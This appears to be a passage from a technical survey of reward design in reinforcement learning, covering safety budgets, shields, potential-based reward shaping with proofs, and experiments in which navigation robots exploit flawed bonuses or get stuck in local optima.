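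In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) aim for a safety limit that holds in every episode. They give the agent a safety budget and add the remaining budget to the state. Each unsafe step reduces the budget, and once it falls below zero, every further step carries an infinite penalty. The agent can therefore take risks while it has budget left and become more careful as the budget runs low. The reward stays state-based because the remaining budget contains all the information about earlier steps that the rule needs.

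An algorithm can't learn from infinite numbers, so in practice Sootla and colleagues use a large finite penalty. They prove that the values of the best policies approach those of the infinite version as the penalty grows. With any finite penalty, though, a large enough reward can still justify exceeding the budget.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets limits for individual states, since a limit on a whole trip's cost doesn't guarantee safety at any particular point. A neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state. This gives finer control, but the policy can still break the limits while training searches for multipliers that work.

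*Learning When to Act* (2026) shows that penalising safety violations can be much less effective than blocking them. Its agents decide how long to wait between control signals to a machine, where longer waits save communication but can let the machine leave its safe range. One version overrides the agent whenever a check predicts a violation, which prevents all violations. Another version penalises violations through a Lagrange multiplier, with a 1% limit on the violation rate. Even with the best policy saved during training, its violation rates were 8% on a pendulum and 35% on a simulated quadrotor. By the end of training they were 43% and 59%. The final pendulum rate had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which suggests that some runs had almost no violations and others had them nearly all the time. On both machines, the agents with the override also waited longer on average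 than those with the multiplier.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks each action and blocks those that are too dangerous. It can work during training as well as afterwards. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to build one. The engineer supplies a model of the environment that includes everything relevant to safety, along with a definition of an unsafe state, such as being in lava. A program then calculates a risk for every state and action:

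$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s').$$

Here $p_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ if the robot behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If every action's risk exceeds $\delta$, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

Suppose a grid has icy cells beside the lava. Each move on the ice has a 10% chance of sliding the robot one cell towards the lava, and any move without a slide takes it off the ice. The risk of entering the lava is 10% from a cell next to it, 1% from one cell further away, because the robot would have to slide twice, and 0.1% from the cell after that. A threshold of 0.01 therefore keeps the robot out of the cells next to the lava, and a threshold of 0.001 also keeps it out of the cells one step further away.

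Pranger and Könighofer tested these two thresholds on a MiniGrid map with slippery tiles, where agents earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into lava. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agents fell in only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into lava throughout training. In a second task, a patrolling opponent could catch the agent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, while the shielded one soon reached the goal. A shield can thus speed up learning because the agent doesn't have to discover the dangers itself.

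There are two common ways to apply a shield. The first removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, which requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. The second replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, which works with any algorithm but can distort learning. For example, if the agent chooses to drive into lava but the shield steers it away and it then reaches the goal, the algorithm may give credit to the choice to drive into lava. A policy trained this way could be dangerous if the engineer later removed the shield.

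A limit on each action's risk doesn't limit the risk of a whole trip. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that a shield can allow each of two actions even though a policy that takes both exceeds the intended limit. The shield's risk estimate for each action assumes that the robot will be as careful as possible afterwards, but the robot may then take another permitted risk. Fifty independent 1% risks give a 39% chance of an accident. The paper develops shields that guarantee a limit for the whole trip.

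The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model. If the real ice is twice as slippery as the model assumes, a move to which the shield assigns a 1% risk has a 4% risk, because an accident requires two slides. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates models of MiniGrid maps automatically, but for other tasks the engineer has to write them, and the current version handles only a small number of states. A robot with cameras on a busy street has far too many, unless the engineer can reduce the safety problem to a few quantities such as speed and distance to the nearest obstacle.

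Two other projects let the agent learn the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for the transition probabilities and allows only policies that are safe for every value in that range. This keeps the robot within its risk limit with high confidence during and after training, and the shield becomes less restrictive as data narrows the range. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates its shield during training and describes the difficulty this creates. To learn whether a blocked action is really dangerous, the agent needs data from beyond what the shield allows, which it can collect only by taking the risk.

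## Adding guidance without changing the best policy

A shield can keep a robot out of lava, but it can't stop a badly designed bonus from making circling more profitable than arriving. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of guidance that avoids this problem. The engineer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which estimates how good the state is. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. On top of the base reward $R$, each step then earns

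$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving to a state with higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back to one with lower potential brings a penalty of about the same size. The theorem is that the same policies are optimal with and without this extra reward, even if the potential is a poor guide to the task.

Klassen fixes the bicycle's one-sided bonus by giving the four cells potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a forward move still earns 2 after the step penalty of 1, but a backward move now earns −4. A round trip therefore loses 2, as it did without the guidance.

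The table shows the discounted returns from the first cell, with a potential of 0 at the goal.

| γ | Policy | Base reward | One-sided bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Shuttling forever | −100 | 51 | −100 |
| 0.99 | Riding straight to the goal | 94 | 103 | 94 |
| 0.999 | Shuttling forever | −1,000 | 501 | −1,000 |
| 0.999 | Riding straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |

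The last column equals the base reward because the first cell has a potential of 0. If the bicycle started in the second cell, shaping would lower every policy's return by 3.

### Two proofs

One proof starts from the best achievable Q-values, $Q^*$. They satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

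We subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the bracket and subtract it again:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. The equation has only one solution, so the best Q-values in the shaped task are $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same steps work for the Q-values of any fixed policy, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return still falls 0.05 short after shaping.

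The other proof adds up the guidance over an episode. For three steps, the sum is

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The robot gains each potential on arriving in a state and loses it again on leaving, so everything in between cancels. After $T$ steps, what remains is

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

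The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. Every policy then gets the same total guidance, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, which makes the base and shaped rewards an unhackable pair. This proof doesn't depend on what the robot can observe, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar can apply it to robots that see only a small patch of the grid.

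Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, develop the analogy with physics that gave potentials their name. A hiker's gain in gravitational energy depends on the starting and final heights, not on the path. They also prove a converse for endless tasks, that a bounded reward must be a difference of potentials if it gives the same total along every path from a given starting state.

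In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that loops can earn some guidance. On the lava grid, let the potential be minus the straight-line distance to the goal. A robot that turns on the spot at the start, 8.49 cells away, earns $-0.99 \times 8.49 + 8.49 \approx 0.085$ for every turn. Over an endless episode, the discounted total is 8.49. A robot that drives to the goal collects the same 8.49 in guidance and also gets the goal reward, so looping has no advantage.

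### Why other bonuses lack the guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions, any additive guidance based on single steps that is not a difference of potentials makes a worse policy optimal for some combination of transitions and base reward.

If the engineer lowers the bicycle's one-sided bonus from 3 to 1.9, a round trip loses 0.1 before discounting, so shuttling no longer earns a net reward. But this fix depends on the step cost. If the base reward were 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ shuttling forever would earn about 95, while riding straight to the goal would earn about 6.6.

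Even leaving out the discount factor breaks the guarantee. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, lists $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ among the forms that are safe only for particular transitions. Suppose a robot starts in a state with potential 0. It can enter the goal for a reward of 1, or move to a waiting area with potential 2 and stay there forever for no reward. Without $\gamma$ in the formula, moving to the waiting area earns 2 and staying brings no penalty, so the robot earns more by waiting than by entering the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the move earns 1.98 and each further step loses 0.02. The discounted losses add up to 1.98, which cancels the gain exactly.

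A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the original bicycle bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, as the table shows. But the engineer has to know enough about the task to check this. The original proof of the converse allows for a robot that can jump from any state to any other, which no real robot can do. Jenner and colleagues show that ruling out such jumps doesn't help much. For example, if an engineer knows that the task is a grid world but not where the walls are, potential-based shaping is still the only additive guidance that is certain to be safe.

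With full knowledge of the transitions, the choice widens. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise the changes that preserve the best policies in that case. A new reward $R'$ qualifies if there is a function $\Psi$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for exactly the actions that were optimal before. An engineer who could check this would already know the best actions, so the result is of little use for designing guidance for an unsolved task.

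Guidance that depends on earlier steps can also leave the best policy unchanged. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar places, for example, depend on where the agent has been and are not usually differences of potentials. Bahrpeyma describes a method called Generalized Reward Matching, which subtracts each bonus later in the episode, scaled up to offset discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 on step 10 could lead to a deduction of $0.99^{-5} \approx 1.05$ on step 15, so the two cancel after discounting.

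### Potentials at the end of an episode

When an episode ends after $N$ steps, the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the return and depends on where the robot stopped. Grześ gives an example with two one-step episodes from the same state, which has potential 0. One action ends the episode with a reward of 100, in a state with potential 10. The other ends it with a reward of 0, in a state with potential 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first episode has a shaped return of 109.9 and the second has 990. The worse action now has the higher return, although the guidance has the right form at every step.

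The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in whatever state an episode ends in. The two returns are then 100 and 0 again. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the guidance on the last step instead. This doesn't work because the leftover term is then the potential of the second-to-last state, which can be just as misleading.

A time limit also ends the episode, so the state in which the robot runs out of time needs a potential of 0 in that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in others. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that forgetting this on the lava grid, with its limit of 324 steps and potentials between −1 and 1, can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most $2\gamma^{324}$. This bound grows with the discount factor, from 0.08 for $\gamma = 0.99$ to 1.4 for $\gamma = 0.999$, which is more than the goal reward.

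Without discounting, there is a little more freedom. All endings can share any one potential, because every episode then gets the same extra amount.

When the other potentials are negative, setting the final potential to 0 rewards any move that ends the episode. Suppose lava ends the episode and the potential is $-d/8.49$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal. When the robot drives from (3,1) into the lava, its potential rises from −0.85 to 0, so it earns 0.85 for dying. The best policy still avoids lava, because a robot that reaches the goal gets the same total guidance plus the goal reward. But a robot that has never reached the goal hasn't learned this. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predict that shaping on their grid will increase deaths early in training, while the policy is still nearly random.

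### Potentials that change during training

An engineer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that this is safe if each step uses the potentials from the times when the robot arrived in the two states:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t).$$

The sum still cancels, because the robot loses exactly as much on leaving a state as it gained on arrival. Suppose a state has a potential of 5 when the robot arrives, and the engineer lowers it to 2 before the robot leaves. Leaving must still subtract 5 from the robot's reward. If it subtracted only 2, the robot would gain about 3 from the visit.

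To test the result, Devlin and Kudenko gave each state in a maze a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the robot entered it. The potentials never converged and contained no information about the maze. Q-learning still found the shortest route of 41 steps, but more slowly than without shaping. More recent work relies on the same proof. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for example, the potential improves throughout training.

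Bahrpeyma is more cautious about how far the proof extends. Many programs store old steps and learn from them again later. If such a program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both gives valid shaping for the moment, but the learner then faces a slightly different task after each update. Bahrpeyma also distinguishes cases by what the potential depends on:

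| Type of potential | Condition | What shaping preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, in an endless task | Bounded potential and γ below 1 | The best policies |
| Fixed, in a task with episodes | An ending potential that the robot's actions can't affect, usually 0 | The best policies |
| Changing on a preset schedule | Potentials paired as above, with the same conditions on bounds and endings | The ranking of all policies |
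| Changing with the learner's own estimates | The same, with those estimates treated as part of the state | The ranking in this larger problem, which need not carry over to the original task |

The last row matters in practice because programs often generate potentials from what the agent has learned so far. Devlin and Kudenko say their proof justifies methods that do this. Under Bahrpeyma's stricter reading, the original task needs a separate argument.

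### Shaping as a starting guess

For Q-learning with a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the initial guess of the Q-values, for better or worse. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward on top of the base reward. The other receives only the base reward, but every entry for state $s$ starts at $\Phi(s)$.

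Suppose both have the same experience, and the second learner's entries have so far stayed exactly $\Phi(s)$ above the first's. The correction to the second learner's table is proportional to

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big) - \big(Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the first learner's table. Moving the potentials to the front gives

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

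which is the correction to the first learner's table, shaping reward included. Since both tables change by the same amount, the gap between them stays $\Phi(s)$. It is the same for every action in a state, so both learners choose actions in the same way, as long as their choices depend only on differences between entries. This is true of the usual rule of taking the best-looking action and occasionally a random one.

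An engineer using a table can therefore fill it with the potentials at the start instead of adding a shaping reward. The equivalence also explains why wrong guidance does no permanent harm: experience gradually corrects the initial values. It doesn't extend to potentials that change during training, because a table filled at the start can't include later changes. Bahrpeyma adds that it may not hold for neural networks either.

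A bad first guess can still waste a lot of time. In the lava grid with the goal reward, if the potential is minus the distance, every entry at the start effectively begins at −8.49. If the robot first tries a turn, the updated entry is $0.99 \times (-8.49) \approx -8.40$ with a learning rate of 1. The turn now looks better than moving forward, which the robot hasn't tried, so it will choose the turn again the next time it faces that way. With the minimum-time reward, the same turn would get −9.40, and the robot would try something else. The same potential works much better with the minimum-time reward than with the goal reward, although both rewards rank all policies identically.

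### Shifting and scaling the potential

Müller and Kudenko (2025) turn this observation into a design rule in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If every entry in the table starts at $Q_{\text{init}}$, the first attempt at an action raises its entry only if the shaped reward is greater than $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$. So if the table starts at zero, steps in the right direction should receive a positive shaped reward and all other steps a negative one.

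An engineer can do this by adding a constant to the potential. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ in every state raises each reward by $b$, except on the last step of an episode, because the final potential must stay 0. The table shows three potentials for the lava grid, all with a goal reward of 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and lava that ends the episode.

| Potential before the end | Forward from (1,1) | Turn at (2,1) | From (3,1) into lava | From (7,6) into the goal |
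|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-d/8.49$ | +0.09 | +0.009 | +0.85 | +1.12 |
| $1 - d/8.49$ | +0.08 | −0.001 | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| $8.49 - d$ | +0.67 | −0.007 | −1.27 | −6.49 |

All three potentials preserve the best policy, but only the second gives every one of these steps the right sign. The first rewards useless turns and death. The third is so large that it penalizes reaching the goal, because the robot gains a reward of 1 but loses its whole potential of 7.49. When the value table starts at zero, Müller and Kudenko's bounds require potentials between 0 and 1 here to avoid both errors.

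They tested the rule on a grid with a potential that led straight to the goal. With a reward only at the goal, the robot learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting values in the table. With a reward of −1 per step, runs with the matching shift either succeeded quickly or not at all. Cancelling the −1 at their discount factor of 0.95 takes a shift of about −20, so the robot earned a reward of roughly 20 whenever an episode ended, even if it ran out of time. Some robots kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. Cancelling the step penalty also removes the pressure that makes Q-learning search systematically. Some runs with the wrong shift were improving by the end, perhaps because they still had that pressure.

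Small steps cause another problem, which no constant shift can fully solve. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal and its potential is $1 - d/10$. One metre from the goal, the potential is 0.9. If the robot moves 5 centimetres per step, it earns $0.99 \times 0.905 - 0.9 \approx -0.004$ for moving towards the goal. It would need to move about 9 centimetres per step to earn a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so that the improvement needed for a positive reward is the same everywhere.

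### What happens in actor-critic methods

In PPO and similar methods, the critic is the network that learns the value function $V(s)$. These methods judge an action by the error in the critic's prediction, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show what happens if the critic for the shaped task has learned $V - \Phi$:

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big(V(s') - \Phi(s')\big) - \big(V(s) - \Phi(s)\big) = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

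The potentials cancel, so the policy gets the same updates as it would without shaping. The guidance can therefore help only before the critic has learned to account for the potential, or through side effects such as reward rescaling.

Methods without a critic benefit even less from potential-based shaping. If the policy-gradient update uses the complete return, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_t)$ from the return that follows step $t$. This is a baseline, so it leaves the average update unchanged. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the same identity for language models. A good potential can make the updates less noisy, but the basic policy-gradient method can't use it as a substitute for finding the goal.

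### What the theorem leaves open

Bahrpeyma separates the question of whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original one from the question of whether the shaped task is easier to learn. The theorem addresses only the first. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by drawing exploration away from useful states. But lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state that "Damage is limited because optimal policy remains unchanged". An unchanged optimal policy helps only if training finds it, and training often failed to do so on the lava grid.

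Even a perfect potential may not help. The optimal value function $V^*$ is the best possible potential because it gives every optimal action an expected shaped reward of 0 and every other action a negative one. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested it with PPO in a trading game simple enough to solve exactly. Shaping raised the payoff in three of five pairs of runs, where both runs in a pair had the same starting weights and market data. The average gain was 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful effect, but the potential clearly didn't make the task easy.

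The theorem also doesn't limit what a robot does while it is learning. It compares the total returns of policies, but a robot in training responds to individual rewards. When the distance is the potential, the robot at the start of the lava grid earns a bonus for each of the two moves that bring it to the edge of the lava. Keeping the robot safe during training still requires a shield or something similar.

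Shaping also preserves any mistakes in the base reward. The driving reward published with CARLA ranked a crash above staying parked, and potential-based shaping that handles episode endings correctly would not change that ranking or its margin.

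## What experiments on navigation and reaching show

Adding a guiding reward doesn't necessarily speed up learning, even when it leaves the best policy unchanged, so researchers have to measure its effect by training many agents that differ only in their reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did this with 160 PPO runs on MiniGrid, using ten seeds for each combination of reward, map and field of view. They chose their main comparisons and statistical tests before starting the runs.

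### Four rewards on the same grid

Half of the maps had a line of lava with one gap. The other half had an ordinary wall with one gap, which blocks the robot but doesn't harm it. The robot saw a patch of either 7×7 or 5×5 cells and had no memory. Every robot earned MiniGrid's default reward for arriving. Under the sparse reward it earned nothing else, and the other three rewards added guidance:

- The straight-line potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by that distance at the start.
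- The shortest-path potential is minus the number of moves on the shortest route around walls and lava, again divided by its starting value.
- The step-closer bonus pays for every move that reduces the straight-line distance and charges nothing for moving away.

The program computed the distances from the full map, which the robot never saw. Every 20,000 steps, the program tested the robot on 20 maps not used in training. The area under the curve of success rate over training measures how quickly a robot learned. A robot that always succeeded would score 1, and one that failed for the first half of training and then always succeeded would score 0.5.

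The table gives the mean area and the standard deviation across runs. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs never learned, meaning they ended with a success rate below 10%.

| Map and view | Sparse | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Step-closer bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 ± 0.32 (1) | 0.45 ± 0.35 (3) | 0.84 ± 0.09 (0) | 0.00 ± 0.00 (10) |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 ± 0.29 (2) | 0.45 ± 0.31 (1) | 0.79 ± 0.12 (0) | – |
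| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 ± 0.10 (0) | 0.90 ± 0.08 (0) | 0.88 ± 0.13 (0) | 0.00 ± 0.00 (10) |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 ± 0.05 (0) | 0.82 ± 0.06 (0) | 0.65 ± 0.45 (3) | – |

On the lava maps, the shortest-path potential sped up learning and made it far more reliable. Its advantage over the sparse reward was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but much clearer with the smaller view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential was no better than the sparse reward on the lava maps, and it was worse on the wall maps with the smaller view (p = 0.002).

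The lava maps left more room for improvement because robots trained with the sparse reward had trouble finding the gap. In the first 50,000 steps, 61% of their training episodes ended in lava. After about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts, and at the end of training the robot had not crossed the line in 88% of the timeouts. The robots had learned to avoid the lava before they learned where to get through it. A robot can bump along a wall unharmed, which presumably makes the gap easier to find by chance.

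On the fixed map used earlier, lava fills column 4 except for a gap at row 5. The straight-line potential guides the robot poorly toward this gap. Suppose the robot is at (3,5), directly in front of the gap.

| Move from (3,5) | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|
| Into the gap at (4,5) | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Past the gap to (3,6) | +0.05 | −0.08 |

The straight-line potential also rewards a robot that misses the gap, and continues to reward it until it reaches (3,7), which is level with the goal but separated from it by lava. In the experiment with the larger view, 23% of test episodes with this potential timed out before the robot crossed the line, compared with 6% for the shortest-path potential.

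### Deaths in early training

During the first 500,000 training steps, shaping also increased the share of episodes that ended with a robot in lava.

| View | Sparse | Shortest-path potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.533 |
| 5×5 | 0.187 | 0.430 | 0.582 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase, because a step into lava takes the robot from a negative potential to 0 and so earns a bonus. With the straight-line potential, a robot halfway to the goal earns about 0.5 for stepping into lava, but at most about 0.12 for stepping towards the goal.

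This doesn't fully explain why the straight-line potential led to so many more deaths than the shortest-path one. On the fixed map, stepping into lava from (3,1) earns 0.85 with the straight-line potential and 0.83 with the shortest-path one. The difference in deaths may come from where the robots spent their time, since the straight-line potential draws them to places where lava lies between them and the goal.

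Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried lowering the potential by 0.118 in cells next to lava, but the robots neither learned faster nor died less often. One reason is that a step into lava from one of these cells then earns 0.118 more, because the robot is leaving a cell with a lower potential. The gap is also next to lava, so the only safe route goes through a cell with a lowered potential.

Robots with the step-closer bonus had the lowest death rate in early episodes on the lava maps, 7.7%, because they were going round in circles.

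### A bonus with which no robot learned

None of the 20 runs with the step-closer bonus learned the task, although the bonus uses the same distances as the straight-line potential. It has the same flaw as the bonus that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles.

On the fixed map, the shortest safe route earns a discounted total of about 1.8, including the bonuses. The robot can instead drive down to (3,7) and go back and forth between that cell and (2,7). Each round trip takes two moves and four turns and earns 0.118. If the robot never stopped, its discounted total from the start would be about 2.3.

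Pacing over a longer stretch earns even more, because the robot spends less of its time turning. The trained robots seem to have learned to do this. They collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses per timed-out episode, whereas shuttling between two cells could earn only about 7 in 324 steps.

### Loops that remain unexplained

The shortest-path potential failed seriously only on the wall maps with the small view. In three of ten runs there, the robot never learned and went round in loops until time ran out. With the sparse reward, it learned in all ten runs.

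One possible cause of the failures was the small reward that a negative potential gives a robot for staying where it is. In this case it is 0.01 per step at the starting distance, or 3.24 over 324 steps before discounting. In the failed runs, timed-out episodes collected about 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, compared with 2.1 for successful ones. Discounting removes this advantage, but PPO learns from short stretches of an episode and from rescaled rewards, so the reward for staying in place might still have caused the failures.

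Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except where episodes end, which turned the bonus into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation. They suggest two other explanations, which they haven't tested. The critic may be unable to learn the potential from such a small view, since the potential depends on the robot's position on the full map, or the rescaling of rewards may be the cause.

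These results come from two small tasks and one set of PPO settings. A robot with a memory might escape the loops, and different settings might change how much each reward helps.

### Dead ends close to the goal

Robots in other mazes have also got stuck at places that are close to the goal only in a straight line. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated robot a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and otherwise a penalty equal to its final distance from the goal. PPO failed in all five runs. The robot learned to go to a corridor near the goal and stayed there, because any small change to its route left it further away. This is a local optimum, a policy that is better than all similar policies but worse than a very different one. The reward was still highest at the goal, so the robot wasn't exploiting a loophole.

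Local optima can also arise without walls. In another task from the same paper, an agent moves around a 13×13 grid of pixels and switches them on or off to copy a pattern. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. If the pattern has 10 lit pixels out of 169, a random first switch is correct only 6% of the time. The agents quickly learned never to switch a pixel and made no further progress.

Trott and colleagues' remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start with the same goal. Each attempt that misses the goal gets the reward

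$$\min\big(0,\ -d(\text{end}, \text{goal}) + d(\text{end}, \text{other attempt's end})\big).$$

Suppose one of two attempts ends in a dead end 2 metres from the goal. If the other attempt ends in the same place, it gets a reward of −2. If it ends 5 metres from the goal but 6 metres from the dead end, it gets 0, the highest reward possible without reaching the goal. The robot now earns a higher reward for leaving the dead end, even though it ends up further from the goal. The program always learns from the attempt that ended further from the goal. It learns from the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal or the two ended near each other.

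With this method, all five runs solved the maze. It doesn't need a map, but the engineer has to choose what distance counts as "near each other", and in long U-shaped mazes the method worked only when that distance was carefully chosen.

For robot arms, distance may not capture whether the gripper is in a position to do the task. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* describes a 2026 example in which an expert-written reward encourages an arm to bring its gripper close to a drawer handle. The gripper can end up pushing against the outside of the handle, where it is very close but can't pull the drawer open.

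### Measuring the way around obstacles

If the straight line to the goal leads into a dead end, an engineer can base the reward on the length of the actual route instead. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two distances for drones flying among poles, frames and cylinders. They used Dijkstra's algorithm to calculate the shortest route from every point and rewarded the drone for each reduction in the remaining length. The drone needed the map only in training and relied on its camera and other onboard measurements during the tests.

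The table gives success rates at four target speeds, each from 400 simulated flights through eight new scenes.

| Training reward and safety measures | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 51.75% | 35% | 21.25% | 0% |
| Shortest-path distance | 62.25% | 67.75% | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| Shortest-path distance and approach penalty | 84.5% | 94% | 52.25% | 37.25% |
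| The same, with a safety filter in flight | 88.75% | 100% | 75% | 47.5% |

The shortest-path reward did better at every speed, and the gap was largest at 7 and 9 metres per second. Each figure in the table comes from 400 flights, so luck in the tests can't account for differences this large. But the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, and that variation was large on the lava maps.

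The approach penalty shows that extra guidance can help in one setting and hurt in another. It applies when the drone approaches the nearest obstacle faster than $kh$, where $h$ is the distance to that obstacle minus a safety margin and $k$ is a constant. If $k$ is 2 per second, a drone 1.5 metres outside the margin can approach at up to 3 metres per second without penalty. The penalty helped greatly at low speeds but slightly reduced success at 7 and 9 metres per second, where small control errors matter more. The safety filter, which corrects the drone's commands during flight, raised success at all four speeds.

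Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that most earlier evidence for obstacle-aware distances comes from rewards that, like the drone's, aren't exactly potential-based. The drone's reward leaves out the discount factor and caps the amount given at each step. Their own experiment is therefore a cleaner comparison, and it also favours the shortest path wherever finding the gap is the main difficulty.

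Luo and Cai (2025), in *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, compared guidance along a single planned path, which can turn out to be blocked, with guidance from a graph of waypoints that covers the whole maze. Their reward pays a fixed bonus whenever the robot gets closer to the goal, measured along the graph, than it has been before in that episode. Circling earns nothing because the robot must improve on its best distance to get another bonus. They add this best distance to the state so that the reward remains state-based.

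Luo and Cai tested a simulated flying robot and a ground vehicle in mazes. When the planned path was open, guidance from either the path or the graph led to success in every test, while curiosity bonuses and a simpler distance-based reward always failed. When obstacles blocked the path, only the graph worked, with a success rate near 100%. The engineer needs a map to build the graph and must compute new distances for each new goal. The robot also gets the same bonus however large the improvement, so it may earn a little more by touching every waypoint than by taking a shortcut. Luo and Cai limit this problem by making the goal reward much larger than the bonus.

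A reward that follows the right route can also fail if it is given in too few places. In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) trained a ball to roll through mazes using several different rewards. The sparse reward gave inconsistent results, the straight-line reward had local optima, and a reward based on the true path did better overall. When they gave the path reward only in every second, third or fourth cell, balls trained with ordinary methods tended to stop in a rewarded cell, because moving on meant first crossing cells with a lower reward. Their alternative method maximises the highest single reward in an episode instead of the sum, so waiting in a rewarded cell gains nothing. It worked at all four spacings.

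Even the length of the shortest path doesn't account for all the work a robot has to do. On the lava grid, turning on the spot doesn't change this length, yet some turns are useful and others waste time. The table shows this for the robot's first action.

| First action | Change in remaining path length | Change in remaining actions |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | −1 |
| Turn right, to face down | 0 | −1 |
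| Turn left, to face the wall | 0 | +1 |

In *ADAPT*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to navigate dark factories by sound and depth sensing, using the negative of the number of remaining actions as the potential. In the noisiest setting, the robot succeeded in 62.9% of episodes, compared with 56.6% when the guidance was based on path length. When it also received its last eight actions as input, the rates were 67.4% and 66.4%. Counting turns, which path length leaves out, therefore seems to matter most when the robot can't tell which way it has just been turning.

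### When the sparse reward gives the better policy

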